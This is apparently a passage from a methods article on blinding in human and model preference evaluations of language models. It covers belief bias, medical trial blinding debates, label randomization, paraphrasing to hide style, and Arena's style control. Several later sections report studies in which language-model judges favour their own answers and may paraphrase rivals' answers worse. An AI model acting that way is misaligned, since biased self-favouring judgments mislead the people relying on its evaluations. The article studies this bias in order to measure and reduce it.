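The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of symmetry. If raters who recognize the trained answer favor it by 10 points, while those who mistake it for the reference are unaffected by that belief, d is still 10 and p is still 0.8, but the bias is 8 points. If only the mistaken belief has an effect, and it lowers the trained answer's win rate by 10 points, the bias is −2 points and the observed win rate is too low.

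Equal shifts are also impossible near the ends of the scale, because a model that wins 97% of comparisons can't gain 5 points. One remedy is to add the missing term for belief to the Bradley-Terry model:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B) + g × b

Here A is the preference-trained model and B is the reference. The variable b is 1 if the rater believes A's answer came from the trained model and −1 if they believe B's did, and g is how strongly that belief affects their choice. When g is 0.5, the rater's belief shifts a true tie by 12 percentage points in either direction, and it raises a 90% win rate by 3.7 points or lowers it by 5.5.

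The formula also applies one d to every pair. Suppose raters always identify the source correctly on half the pairs and do so 60% of the time on the rest, so that p averages 0.8. If belief moves choices by 20 points only on the easily recognized pairs, the bias is 5 points. If it does so only on the harder pairs, the bias is 1 point, although d averages 10 in both cases. The second pattern seems plausible, because belief can probably settle a close call more easily than it can lead a rater to choose a wrong answer, and the sources may be harder to tell apart in close pairs. Differences between raters could make the bias larger than the averages suggest, because regular chatbot users may be both better at recognizing the source and more opinionated about it.

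Raters' confidence also complicates the estimate, because a hesitant guess counts as much toward p as a certain one but probably has less influence on the rating.

### Why comparing right and wrong guesses misleads

If raters base their guesses on which answer they preferred, researchers cannot estimate d directly by comparing the win rate among raters who guessed right with the win rate among those who guessed wrong.

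In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, the preference-trained model wins 70%, and raters' beliefs about which model wrote each answer don't affect their choices. Afterward, in 80% of the comparisons, raters guess that the trained model wrote the answer they preferred.

| | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the trained answer | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Preferred the reference answer | 60 | 240 | 300 |
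| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The trained model won 560 of the 620 comparisons in which raters guessed right (90%) and 140 of the 380 in which they guessed wrong (37%). Belief seems to have a large effect, with a d of about 53 points. With a p of 0.62, the formula gives a bias of 6.4 points and a "corrected" win rate of about 64%, but the uncorrected 70% was right.

None of these raters recognized either model's style, and their blinding index is 0.24 only because one model wins more often. If the models were tied, the same guessing habit would make p exactly 0.5, but the win rate would still differ between right guesses (80%) and wrong guesses (20%).

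A different process could produce the same table. Raters might recognize the trained answer from its style 62% of the time and let that belief sway their choice, so that the trained answer wins 90% of the time when they identify it correctly and 37% when they don't. The correction to 64% would then be appropriate, provided the effect is symmetric. No analysis of the 1,000 results can distinguish these two cases, because the counts are identical. Real results probably reflect a mix of both processes.

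### The dispute over testing the blind in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. In 2004, the *BMJ* published a study of how often trials report whether their blinding worked, and then several letters criticizing the practice of asking people to guess which treatment was given.

In *Turning a blind eye*, Sackett (2004) objected that guesses at the end of a trial do not distinguish failures of blinding from "successes in pre-trial hunches about efficacy". Thirty years earlier, he and his colleagues had asked the clinicians in a stroke-prevention trial to predict which of four drug regimens each patient had received. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. A clinician who correctly expected one regimen to work best could beat 25% just by naming it for the patients who did well, and a clinician with the wrong hunch could do worse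 than chance in the same way.

Senn (2004) went further and argued that a successful double-blind trial should produce "unblinding through efficacy". If people who recover tend to guess that they had the drug, an effective drug will make the blind appear to have failed. Altman, Schulz and Moher (2004) therefore expected blinds to seem to fail more often in trials of treatments with marked effects. In the worked example, likewise, the index is 0.24 when the trained model wins 70% of comparisons and would be 0.48 if it won 90%.

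The same three people later wrote the 2010 version of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials that more than 400 journals had endorsed. The previous version had asked authors to report how they assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, explain that the new version dropped this request because the practice had no empirical support and there were theoretical doubts about its validity.

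The current CONSORT guideline has not restored the item on reporting whether blinding succeeded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that participants and the people treating them often know how the patient fared, so their guesses about who received which treatment may reflect a broken blind or an accurate idea of whether the treatment works. It encourages researchers who still test the blind to report the results in full, along with their limitations. It also describes checking for possible giveaways before a trial starts as useful, because there are no outcomes yet to influence anyone's guess. For language models, a separate panel that guesses the source of each output serves a similar purpose.

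Other researchers want blinds tested more often. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* discusses three reviews of blinded trials, all written by people who hold this view. Two of the reviews found that only 2% and 8% of the trials had tested the blind. In all three, half or fewer of the tests found that blinding had succeeded. Those who favor testing can take this as evidence that blinds often fail, but if Senn is right, many tests will show a failure even when blinding is sound.

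In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking*, a recent reanalysis of a spinal manipulation trial, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues found adequate blinding in the trial as a whole but much larger treatment effects among participants who were not blind. They caution that in the placebo group, people's earlier response to treatment may have shaped their beliefs about what they had received. It is therefore still hard to tell how much of the difference was caused by failed blinding.

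The objection applies at least as strongly to ratings of text. A patient's recovery is separate from the patient's guess, and for some outcomes a doctor can measure it, whereas a rater's preference and guess are both opinions. A guess that follows from a preference can't have biased that preference, but it may bias later ones. For example, a rater who thinks a longer answer is better, and decides early on that it must therefore be the trained model's, may later favor longer answers because they seem to come from that model.

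### Comparing people who hold the same belief

Discarding trials whose blinding index crosses a cutoff wastes data, and Arandjelović proposed a way to use the results of imperfectly blinded trials. His method groups people by what they believe they received (the treatment, the control or "don't know") and compares treated with untreated people only within each group. Since everyone in a group holds the same belief, its influence should cancel out. The method assumes the outcomes in each group follow a bell curve, calculates how probable each possible size of the treatment effect is, and combines the evidence from the three groups.

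Arandjelović tested his method on simulated trials. In the first, 100 people got the treatment and 100 the control. The treatment's true effect was 0.1, believing one had the treatment added 0.2 to the outcome, and believing one had the control subtracted 0.2. In each arm, 30% guessed right, 10% guessed wrong and 60% were unsure. With these settings, subtracting the control average from the treatment average should give about 0.18, nearly double the true effect. Arandjelović's method gave an estimate very close to 0.1. The Bang index for each arm is 0.20, right at the stricter cutoff, so a trial's result can be heavily biased even when its blind nearly passes the usual test, if beliefs affect the outcome strongly enough.

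Arandjelović says his method also avoids the problem of guesses that people make after seeing the outcome, but his simulations don't show this. They generate outcomes from people's beliefs, or move people between belief groups for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. None of them includes a good outcome leading someone to guess that they had the treatment.

In a small example, raters see one language model answer at a time and call it good or bad. Their beliefs about which model wrote an answer don't affect their verdicts, and they call 70% of the preference-trained model's answers good, compared with 50% of the reference model's. They then guess "preference-trained" for 80% of the answers they liked and 20% of those they didn't.

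| Raters' guess | Trained answers called good | Reference answers called good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Preference-trained" | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| "Reference" | 37% | 20% | 17 points |
| All answers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The true difference is 20 points, but both comparisons between answers with the same guess give a smaller one. Grouping answers by the guess partly groups them by the verdict, which hides some of the real difference in quality. So Arandjelović's method works when beliefs affect outcomes, but introduces bias when outcomes affect beliefs.

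Comparing answers that received the same guess also yields little data when recognition is nearly perfect. Vollmer and colleagues' experts were wrong so rarely that hardly any answers with guideline access shared a guess with answers without it.

### How large the bias is in medicine

Some clinical trials have two people assess the same outcome, one who knows which treatment the patient had and one who doesn't. Because both assess the same patients, differences between patients can't explain why their assessments differ. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed such trials in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012).

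The ratio of odds ratios measures how far unblinded assessment shifts a trial's result. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome, such as a relapse, in the treated group with the odds in the control group. If the odds ratio is 0.70 with blinded assessors and 0.60 with unblinded assessors, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. A value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

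In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. The pooled ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). They consider this moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefits of treatment.

In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared the results of blinded and unblinded trials within the same meta-analyses. They found no evidence of an average difference, whether the people blinded were patients, care providers or outcome assessors. They say that blinding may matter less than many researchers think, but also that their study may have been too imprecise or failed to account for other differences between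 the trials. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

The difference in design could explain much of the disagreement. Blinded and unblinded trials often differ in other ways, such as how well they concealed the next patient's assignment from the people enrolling patients. Pitre and colleagues add that researchers may try harder to blind a trial when bias is a serious risk, and that blinding may have failed in some of the blinded trials. Either would make the results of the two kinds of trial look too similar. They also note that MetaBLIND's results were too imprecise to rule out bias in either direction.

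Comparisons within a trial are more convincing about the effect of knowing the treatment, but they have problems too. One of the three that Pitre and colleagues pooled compared local cancer investigators with blinded central reviewers. Local investigators may know more about the patient in general, so knowing the treatment may not explain the whole gap. Trials that pay to assess everything twice may also be unusual.

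Neither the clinical ratio of 0.86 nor the lack of a difference in MetaBLIND can be carried over to comparisons of language models. Multiplying the odds of a 70% win rate by 0.86 lowers it to about 67%, the same as in the first worked example, but the agreement is a coincidence. The clinical ratio depends on how strong assessors' beliefs were and how often they were right, and both could be very different for raters. The unblinded assessors also knew the treatment for certain, whereas raters infer the source from the text. Clinicians usually hope that a new treatment works, while raters may expect preference training to make a model better or more irritating. The bias also probably depends on how much room the outcome leaves for interpretation. Death leaves almost none, pain leaves much more, and a choice between two adequate answers may leave even more.

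### Randomizing what raters believe

The clinical results are a reason to measure the bias in each comparison. In medicine, Pitre and colleagues recommend doing this with a "study within a trial", a small experiment on methods run inside a larger trial. For language models, this experiment would randomize the labels on the answers. Random labels remove the problem of reverse inference, because a rater's preference can't influence which label an answer gets.

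The developer takes a random sample of pairs from the main comparison, recruits raters from the same population, and randomly assigns each rater to one of the three conditions that Zhu and colleagues used: true labels, swapped labels or no labels. Each rater should stay in the same condition throughout. If the labels were true for some pairs and swapped for others, a rater who had noticed the two styles would soon see that the labels were inconsistent. Always swapping the labels avoids this because each style keeps the same label.

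The results might look like this.

| Labels | Win rate of the preference-trained model |
|---|---|
| True | 72% |
| None | 70% |
| Swapped | 62% |

The win rates under true and swapped labels differ by d, here 10 points. If raters accept the labels and belief shifts the win rate equally in both directions, the win rate without the influence of belief is halfway between the two, at 67%. This estimate does not require collecting guesses from anyone.

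The unlabeled group shows how often raters work out the source for themselves. If all of them form a belief, and a belief has the same effect whether it comes from a label or from the text, their win rate is an average of the other two in which the true-label figure has weight p. So

p = (70 − 62) / (72 − 62) = 0.8

Raters who guess that their favorite answer is the trained one can't distort this estimate of p. But the estimate is very imprecise when d is small, because it divides one small difference by another. Guesses from a separate panel would be a useful check.

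The experiment can't establish that the effect is symmetric, because no group shows what people would choose without a belief about which answer is the trained one. Raters with true labels hold one belief, raters with swapped labels hold the other, and raters without labels hold a mixture of the two. Unless the developer assumes symmetry, it can conclude only that the win rate without either belief lies between 62% and 72%, provided that each belief favors the answer raters think is the trained one. Pairs that the panel mostly couldn't tell apart might narrow this range, because raters who see them without labels probably have no firm belief.

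Some raters may also distrust the labels. To check, the developer could show the labeled pairs to a separate group and ask which answer really came from the trained model. If 90% name the trained model's answer under true labels and 30% do so under swapped labels, the labels changed what 60% of people believed. A 6-point difference in win rate would then imply a d of 6 / 0.6 = 10 points among the people whose belief changed. This calculation assumes that labels affect choices only by changing beliefs about which model wrote each answer. If some raters chose the answer labeled as trained because they thought the researcher wanted them to, the estimate of d would be too large.

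Measuring d to within 5 points takes about 670 independent ratings under each labeling, and more if each rater judges many pairs. With p at 0.8, an error of 5 points in d changes the estimated bias by only 1.5 points, so a rough estimate of d can be useful. A developer who mainly wants to know whether belief could have reversed the result can look at just the results with swapped labels. In the example, the preference-trained model still won 62% of comparisons when its answers carried the reference model's label.

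## Removing recognizable style before rating

Estimating the bias after a blind has failed requires extra raters and several assumptions. A developer can also try to remove whatever reveals the source before anyone rates the answers. The methods range from showing both answers in the same font to replacing every sentence. Methods that change more of the text are more likely to change an answer's content.

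Sun and colleagues tried several of these changes on the output of their chat, instruct and base models. They used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarize. The table shows how often a classifier then identified the right model.

| Change to the text | Chat models (chance 20%) | Instruct models (chance 25%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Instruction to be brief | not tested | 93.0% | not tested |
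| Instruction to use plain text | not tested | 91.4% | not tested |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

(The paper's main results give 97.1% for unaltered chat answers.)

Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on thousands of labeled examples of the altered texts. The table therefore measures how much information about the source those classifiers could still use. It doesn't measure whether a rater who knows a model's original style would still recognize the model after the texts were altered.

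### Formatting and identifying words

The smallest change a developer can make is to show both answers in the same font and layout. The developer can also delete the symbols that produce bold type, headings and lists. These changes remove differences that raters can see at a glance, but they leave the wording, which can be enough to identify a model.

Converting answers to plain text can also make them worse, especially the ones that use more formatting. A table of doses becomes a run of numbers, and a list of ten steps may lose its numbering. Code can break because it uses the same symbols for other purposes. A script that deletes double asterisks to remove bold type will turn the Python expression 2**3, which equals 8, into 23.

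Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, removed model names, metadata and formatting from five systems' answers to 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They report that none of the three oncologists who scored the answers "reported recognizing or suspecting model identity". But they don't mention asking the oncologists to guess which system wrote each answer, and people may not volunteer a suspicion. One of the systems, HopeAI, combined results from clinical trials and scored 74% for comprehensiveness, compared with 29% to 36% for the other four. An oncologist might have learned to recognize such answers by their content, even with the formatting removed.

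In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a research assistant removed the chatbots' names and characteristic formatting, and five health professionals received the answers as plain text in random order. In the second phase, which resembles a before-and-after comparison, the professionals rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 25 questions with and without a special prompt. In English, the average score for clinical usefulness rose from 3.99 to 4.68 out of 5 with the prompt.

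The raters had designed the prompt themselves, and it set a length limit and standard section headings. Removing formatting symbols doesn't change an answer's length or the words in its headings, so the raters could probably still tell which answers had followed their instructions. They also had reason to expect those answers to be better.

A developer can also delete words that point to the source, such as a model's name, a stock opening or a closing offer of further help. Most readers would hardly miss an opening like "Certainly", but raters may need citations to judge the answer, even though citations can also reveal the source. Deleting citations was not enough to blind the experts in Vollmer and colleagues' study.

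In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 U.S. physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, mostly to questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. A display program gave all the answers the same appearance. They randomly assigned physicians, in a ratio of two to one, to see the text alone or the text with citations. They made the text-only comparison their primary analysis and the comparison with citations secondary, because the sources a system cites and how it cites them could reveal the vendor.

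In the text-only version, OpenEvidence's share of wins on accuracy exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The results with citations were similar overall, so visible citations do not seem to explain its lead. The physicians could still have recognized its answers from the text, and Feng and colleagues' account of their blinding doesn't include a guessing test. OpenEvidence led among physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account, but by less among those without one. Account holders may have recognized the tool and favored it, or they may like the kind of answer it gives.

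Hiding the citations also affected what the physicians could judge. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, even though the physicians had not seen its citations. They may have relied on the guidelines and references that some answers name in ordinary sentences. A program that removes citations leaves those names in the text, so they could also have helped physicians recognize the vendor.

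### Instructions about length and format

Another approach is to instruct both versions of the model to write more alike. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on instruct models from 96.3% to 93.0%. A separate instruction to write plain text without lists, bold or italic type lowered it to 91.4%. The instructions made the answers look much more alike, but the classifier could still usually identify their source.

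The instructions also change what the comparison measures. A model that is good at thorough explanations has little chance to show it in 100 words, so a win rate under this limit may not predict which version people would prefer without it. Khan (2026) describes a similar problem in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a study in which five language models ranked one another's answers. Khan required plain text and encouraged concise answers to reduce stylistic bias, but notes that this standardization may itself introduce bias by affecting how different models express their answers.

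In a before-and-after comparison, the two versions may also differ in how well they follow the instruction. A base model may ignore it altogether. Suppose the limit is 100 words, 30% of the reference model's answers exceed it, compared with 5% of the preference-trained model's, and these overruns are independent. In about a third of pairs, exactly one answer will be too long, and in 89% of those pairs it will be the reference model's. The instruction would have created a new clue to which model wrote each answer, for raters who know about the limit or notice that most answers are short.

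### Paraphrase, translation and summary

The next step is to have a third model paraphrase both answers, which can remove stock openings, overused vocabulary and habitual sentence structures. Even so, Sun and colleagues' new classifiers were right 91.4% of the time on paraphrased answers from the chat models.

They take this as evidence that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. That is plausible, but a paraphrase or a translation can also preserve the order of the points, the number of list items and the approximate length. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese. The one-paragraph summary would have removed most of the layout and much of the difference in length, and accuracy fell to 58.1%, still nearly three times chance.

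Translation has drawbacks that paraphrase doesn't. Raters have to be fluent in the new language, and they may judge a clumsy translation instead of the original answer. Translating the text back into English would remove the need for fluency in the other language but add a second rewrite.

Summarizing answers before rating them removes clues to which model wrote them, but it also discards much of what raters are supposed to judge. If one answer explains a diagnosis in detail and the other only names it, their summaries may look much the same. A developer could use summaries to compare the answers' main points, but not to find out which answer was better.

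A rater who learned a model's style before the study is more like a classifier trained only on original texts than a newly trained one. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers this way, using texts from people and six language models. Four paraphrasing programs, including ChatGPT, each rewrote the test texts three times in succession.

The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of each author's texts the classifier identifies with the share of its attributions that are correct. Their best classifier scored 0.77 on the original texts and 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased them once.

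The two studies used different models and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that paraphrasing makes much of what someone knows about the original styles useless, but leaves plenty of information for telling the models apart to anyone who can learn the new styles. An experienced chatbot user would probably struggle at first to tell which model a paraphrased answer came from, but might learn the new differences over a long session. Paraphrasing is therefore likely to work better when each rater sees only a few pairs.

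Neither study tested a model before and after preference training. Paraphrasing might hide the source better than it did for Sun and colleagues if the training mainly changes openings, vocabulary and layout, but it might hardly help if the training mainly changes which points the model includes.

### The rewriter's own style

A language model that rewrites an answer also adds its own style. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, Tripto and colleagues' classifier attributed most of the ones it misidentified to ChatGPT. The classifier's score fell by an average of 57.1% after the first rewrite when the researchers counted the original author as correct, but by only 6.9% when they counted ChatGPT as correct.

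The rewriter's own style would do little harm if both answers took it on equally. But texts by ChatGPT kept their style through repeated paraphrasing, while those by PaLM 2, an older Google model, changed substantially. If the rewriter writes like one of the two versions, that version's answers may stay nearly unchanged while the other's become more like them. If the preference-trained model did the rewriting, the reference model's answers would take on its style and perhaps some of its polish.

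Using a model from another company lowers this risk but may not remove it, since chat models share many habits. If the reference is a base model, almost any chat model will write more like the preference-trained version than like the reference.

Telling the rewriter to preserve the style helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 markers of style in personal narratives before and after three language models revised them. On average, the markers moved by 1.11 standard deviations when the models were told to improve the text, 1.16 when they were told only to rewrite it, and 0.76 when they were told to preserve the author's voice. The amount of change also differed considerably among the three models.

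A large change of style may help with blinding, as long as it affects both answers. But repeating the paraphrase seems to add little. In Tripto and colleagues' tests, the second and third ChatGPT rewrites lowered the classifier's score only from 0.33 to 0.31 and then to 0.29, and each rewrite may also change the meaning.

Dipper, a program built for paraphrasing, lowered the score to 0.38 in one pass. The classifier's mistakes then spread more evenly across the possible authors instead of favoring one. A specialized paraphraser might suit a blind comparison better than a chat model, although a developer would need to check that it preserves the meaning of today's longer answers.

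### Whether rewriting changes the ratings

Most experiments that rewrite answers before judging use language models as judges and look at self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, transferred both answers in each pair into one target style. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them to be "attractive" or "humorous", and each model then judged its own answer against the other model's. The researchers measured self-preference as

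win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate other models give them

For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the excess fell from 18.7 points with the original answers to 7.2 with the attractive ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points when the answers were humorous. It also fell for the two larger models, but by much less. The drop from 2.0 to 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct amounts to about four answers out of 500, which is too few to mean much.

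Rewriting every answer in the same style can remove differences in tone that an ordinary paraphrase might keep, but it makes the answers stranger. For example, a humorous reply to a question about chest pain would mostly annoy raters. A neutral style would be less distracting, but it would still erase any warmth or bluntness in the originals.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five language models compared their own answers with a competitor's on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with known correct answers. The study focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and less likely to choose it.

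The synonyms might have made the answer worse, which would also have lowered its rating. To check, Mahbub and Feng gave the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Recognition is the more likely explanation, because the change affected these judges' choices much less and human raters considered the original and altered versions equal in quality across 500 examples.

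Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like its own. Recognition and self-preference increased. They conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge picked the one it agreed with and took it to be its own. Alternatively, the paraphrase may have damaged the competitor's answer, since they describe quality checks only for the synonyms. A judge that believes an answer is wrong may not paraphrase it well.

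Human raters might react similarly. If the style is removed, a physician who expects the later version to be more accurate might assume that it wrote whichever answer she agrees with.

Results with human raters are scarcer. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) describes a role-play dataset in which the intended better reply came from a novel, film or television script and the worse one from a language model. Annotators disagreed with the intended choice 14.2% of the time, but much less often after DeepSeek restyled the human-written replies to resemble model text.

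The paper attributes the change in raters' choices to removing a bias in favor of the model's style. But DeepSeek appears to have rewritten only the human replies, and it may also have made them clearer or better suited to the conversation. The result shows that rewriting can change people's choices, but not whether they changed because raters were less biased or because the replies were better. Rewriting the model's replies too would have made the result easier to interpret, though DeepSeek could still have improved one side more than the other.

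### How rewriting changes the answers themselves

A rewriter may correct mistakes without being asked. If the reference model wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the rewriter may change Sydney to Canberra. It can also finish a broken-off sentence or remove repetition. These repairs help the weaker answer more because it has more to repair. If 20% of the reference model's answers and 10% of the preference-trained model's contain an error, and the rewriter fixes half of each, the gap in error rates shrinks from 10 points to 5.

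Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase 200 preferred and 200 rejected answers, with instructions to reuse as few of the original words as possible while keeping the key information and nuance. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 had kept their meaning. The other was for a prompt with one correct answer, such as the name of a country, which leaves nothing to paraphrase. Another model flagged 9 of the full 400 as potentially invalid.

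This is a reasonable result, but one failure in a sample of 40 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. A reader checking for the same general meaning might also miss a change in how confident the answer sounds.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) finds that such changes are common enough to distort the certainty of rewritten text, even when its length barely changes. The paper used medical reports and a collection of scientific findings. The reports had about three times as many words such as "may", "might" and "suggest", so they had more expressions of doubt to lose. Automatic scores for similarity in meaning stayed high throughout. Chen and colleagues relied on this kind of check, comparing numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting, which would probably have missed a dropped "may".

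An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison. Someone asks whether giving up dairy will clear their acne, and the two versions of a model reply as follows.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Giving up dairy may help some people, but most of the evidence is observational, so it might not work for you. | Giving up dairy clears up acne. Try it for a month. |
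| Rewritten | Observational studies show that avoiding dairy helps people with acne. | Avoiding dairy gets rid of acne. Give it a month. |

The rewritten first answer is still about dairy, acne and observational studies, so it would score well on similarity to the original. But it omits the original's most useful point, that the diet might not work. It also changes "may help some people" to "helps people", which is a claim the original didn't make.

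Suppose 30% of the prompts in a study produce a pair like this, and the cautious version wins 65% of those comparisons before rewriting and 50% afterward. Its overall win rate falls by 4.5 points. A developer who didn't check for lost hedges might conclude that the original lead came from raters recognizing the model.

Even a perfect paraphrase will leave some content that reveals the source, for example if the preference-trained model nearly always mentions side effects and the reference model rarely does.

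### A procedure with checks

A developer should begin with the lightest change and use a heavier one only if people can still recognize the source. Testing each change on a few hundred answers, with a classifier or a small panel, would show which ones hide the source well enough to justify the damage to the answers. After choosing a method, the developer could run the study in four steps.

1. **Rewrite both answers in the same way.** The same rewriter should handle every answer with the same instructions and settings. It should receive each answer separately, with no indication of its source. Leaving out the user's question may also help, since a model that sees the question may be tempted to answer it. Even an answer that already looks neutral should go through the rewriter, or the untouched answers will stand out.

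2. **Compare each rewrite with its original.** People who don't know the source should look for changed facts, numbers, warnings, refusals and expressions of doubt. They should count errors that the rewriter fixed as well as errors that it added, and the developer should report the totals for each version of the model. Code can be tested more directly. When Mahbub and Feng restyled programs, they required the new program to match the original on every test case.

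3. **Repeat the guessing test.** A separate panel should guess the source of the original answers, and another should do the same for the rewritten ones. Giving part of the second panel some labeled rewritten answers beforehand would show whether raters could learn the remaining differences during a long study.

4. **Collect ratings of both forms.** The developer should randomly assign each rater to read either original or rewritten answers, using the same prompts for both groups. Someone who reads both forms could use one to work out the source of the other.

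Dropping pairs that fail the second step changes the set of prompts, because it removes more of the answers that are hard to rewrite, which may be the cautious ones. If the developer drops these pairs, it should drop the same ones from both groups and report the original win rate with and without them. Correcting the rewrite by hand keeps the pair, but whoever corrects it must not know the answer's source.

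The results might look like this.

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the preference-trained model | 70% | 64% |
| Blinding index from the separate panels | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rewriting made the source harder to recognize, and the win rate fell by 6 points, but raters' expectations don't necessarily explain the whole fall. If the experiment with random labels had put the effect of belief, d, at 10 points, the formula (d/2)(2p − 1) would give a bias of 3 points for the original answers and 1 point for the rewritten ones. Better blinding would then explain only 2 points of the fall. The other 4 could come from raters liking the original style, from the rewriter making some answers worse or better, or from chance. With about 670 independent ratings in each group, the 6-point difference is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

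If the win rate had stayed at 70% after rewriting, that would have been some evidence that recognizable style had not produced the result. The evidence would have been stronger if the second step had found few changes in meaning, because damage to the reference model's answers could have kept the win rate at 70% even if rewriting had removed a bias toward the trained model. If the guessing test shows that raters still recognize the source after rewriting, an unchanged win rate is little evidence about whether their expectations affected the ratings.

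## Whether recognizable style is a confounder or part of the effect

When rewriting lowers a preference-trained model's win rate, part of the drop may come from raters who liked the original style but did not know which version wrote it. In that case, the rewriting may have removed something the training achieved, because preference training produced the style and users will see it in every answer. A developer could still treat that part of the lead as a bias and be glad to lose it.

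### Confounders and mediators

A confounder affects the outcome and also differs between the two sides of a comparison for a reason other than the treatment. Suppose a developer tests the reference model on hard questions and the preference-trained model on easy ones. The trained model will score higher even if the training did nothing. Question difficulty is a confounder, and the developer should adjust for it or give both models the same questions.

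A mediator is a step on the path from the treatment to the outcome. Exercise lowers blood pressure partly by making people lose weight, so weight is a mediator. A researcher who holds weight fixed measures how exercise affects blood pressure apart from weight loss. That may be worth knowing, but it understates the full effect of taking up exercise.

In a before-and-after comparison with the same prompts and settings, style is a mediator because training changes the style, which in turn changes the rating. Adjusting for style therefore answers a different question, whereas adjusting for a confounder would correct the answer to the original one.

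A difference in style can also come from the way a test was set up. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes people cast during ordinary chats. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers in markdown when Scale AI called them through the API, and they tended to rank lower. If they normally use markdown in OpenAI's own app, the difference came from the test setup, and correcting for it makes the comparison fairer. Similarly, if a developer told only one of two checkpoints to use headings, that instruction would be the confounder, even though it would act through style.

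### Three quantities

A developer who compares two versions may want to know any of these:

- The total effect is the trained version's advantage, in content and style together, among readers who don't know the source.
- The style-fixed effect is the advantage it would have among the same readers if both versions wrote in the same style.
- The belief bias is the change in the result that comes from raters' beliefs about which version wrote each answer.

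A study that hides only the models' names measures the total effect plus the belief bias. Style contributes to both, because raters may like it and may also use it to recognize which version they are reading. Under a perfect blind, raters could not recognize the version but could still prefer its style. Holding style fixed removes its appeal and any recognition that depends on it, but raters could still recognize a version by its content, as the experts in Vollmer and colleagues' study may have done.

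### Style control on Arena

The best-known adjustment for style comes from LM Arena, the voting site now called Arena. LMSYS introduced it in 2024 in the post *Does style matter?*, which began with the puzzle of why GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, ranked high while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

LMSYS added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

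log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the votes. Before a final normalization, the difference in a feature x is

(x for A − x for B) / (x for A + x for B)

This makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. When the two answers match on all four features, every z is zero and only the strengths remain. The adjusted strengths therefore predict which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting.

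Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. A model that wins 62% of its comparisons while always having that advantage in length would win 56% after adjusting for length.

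The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

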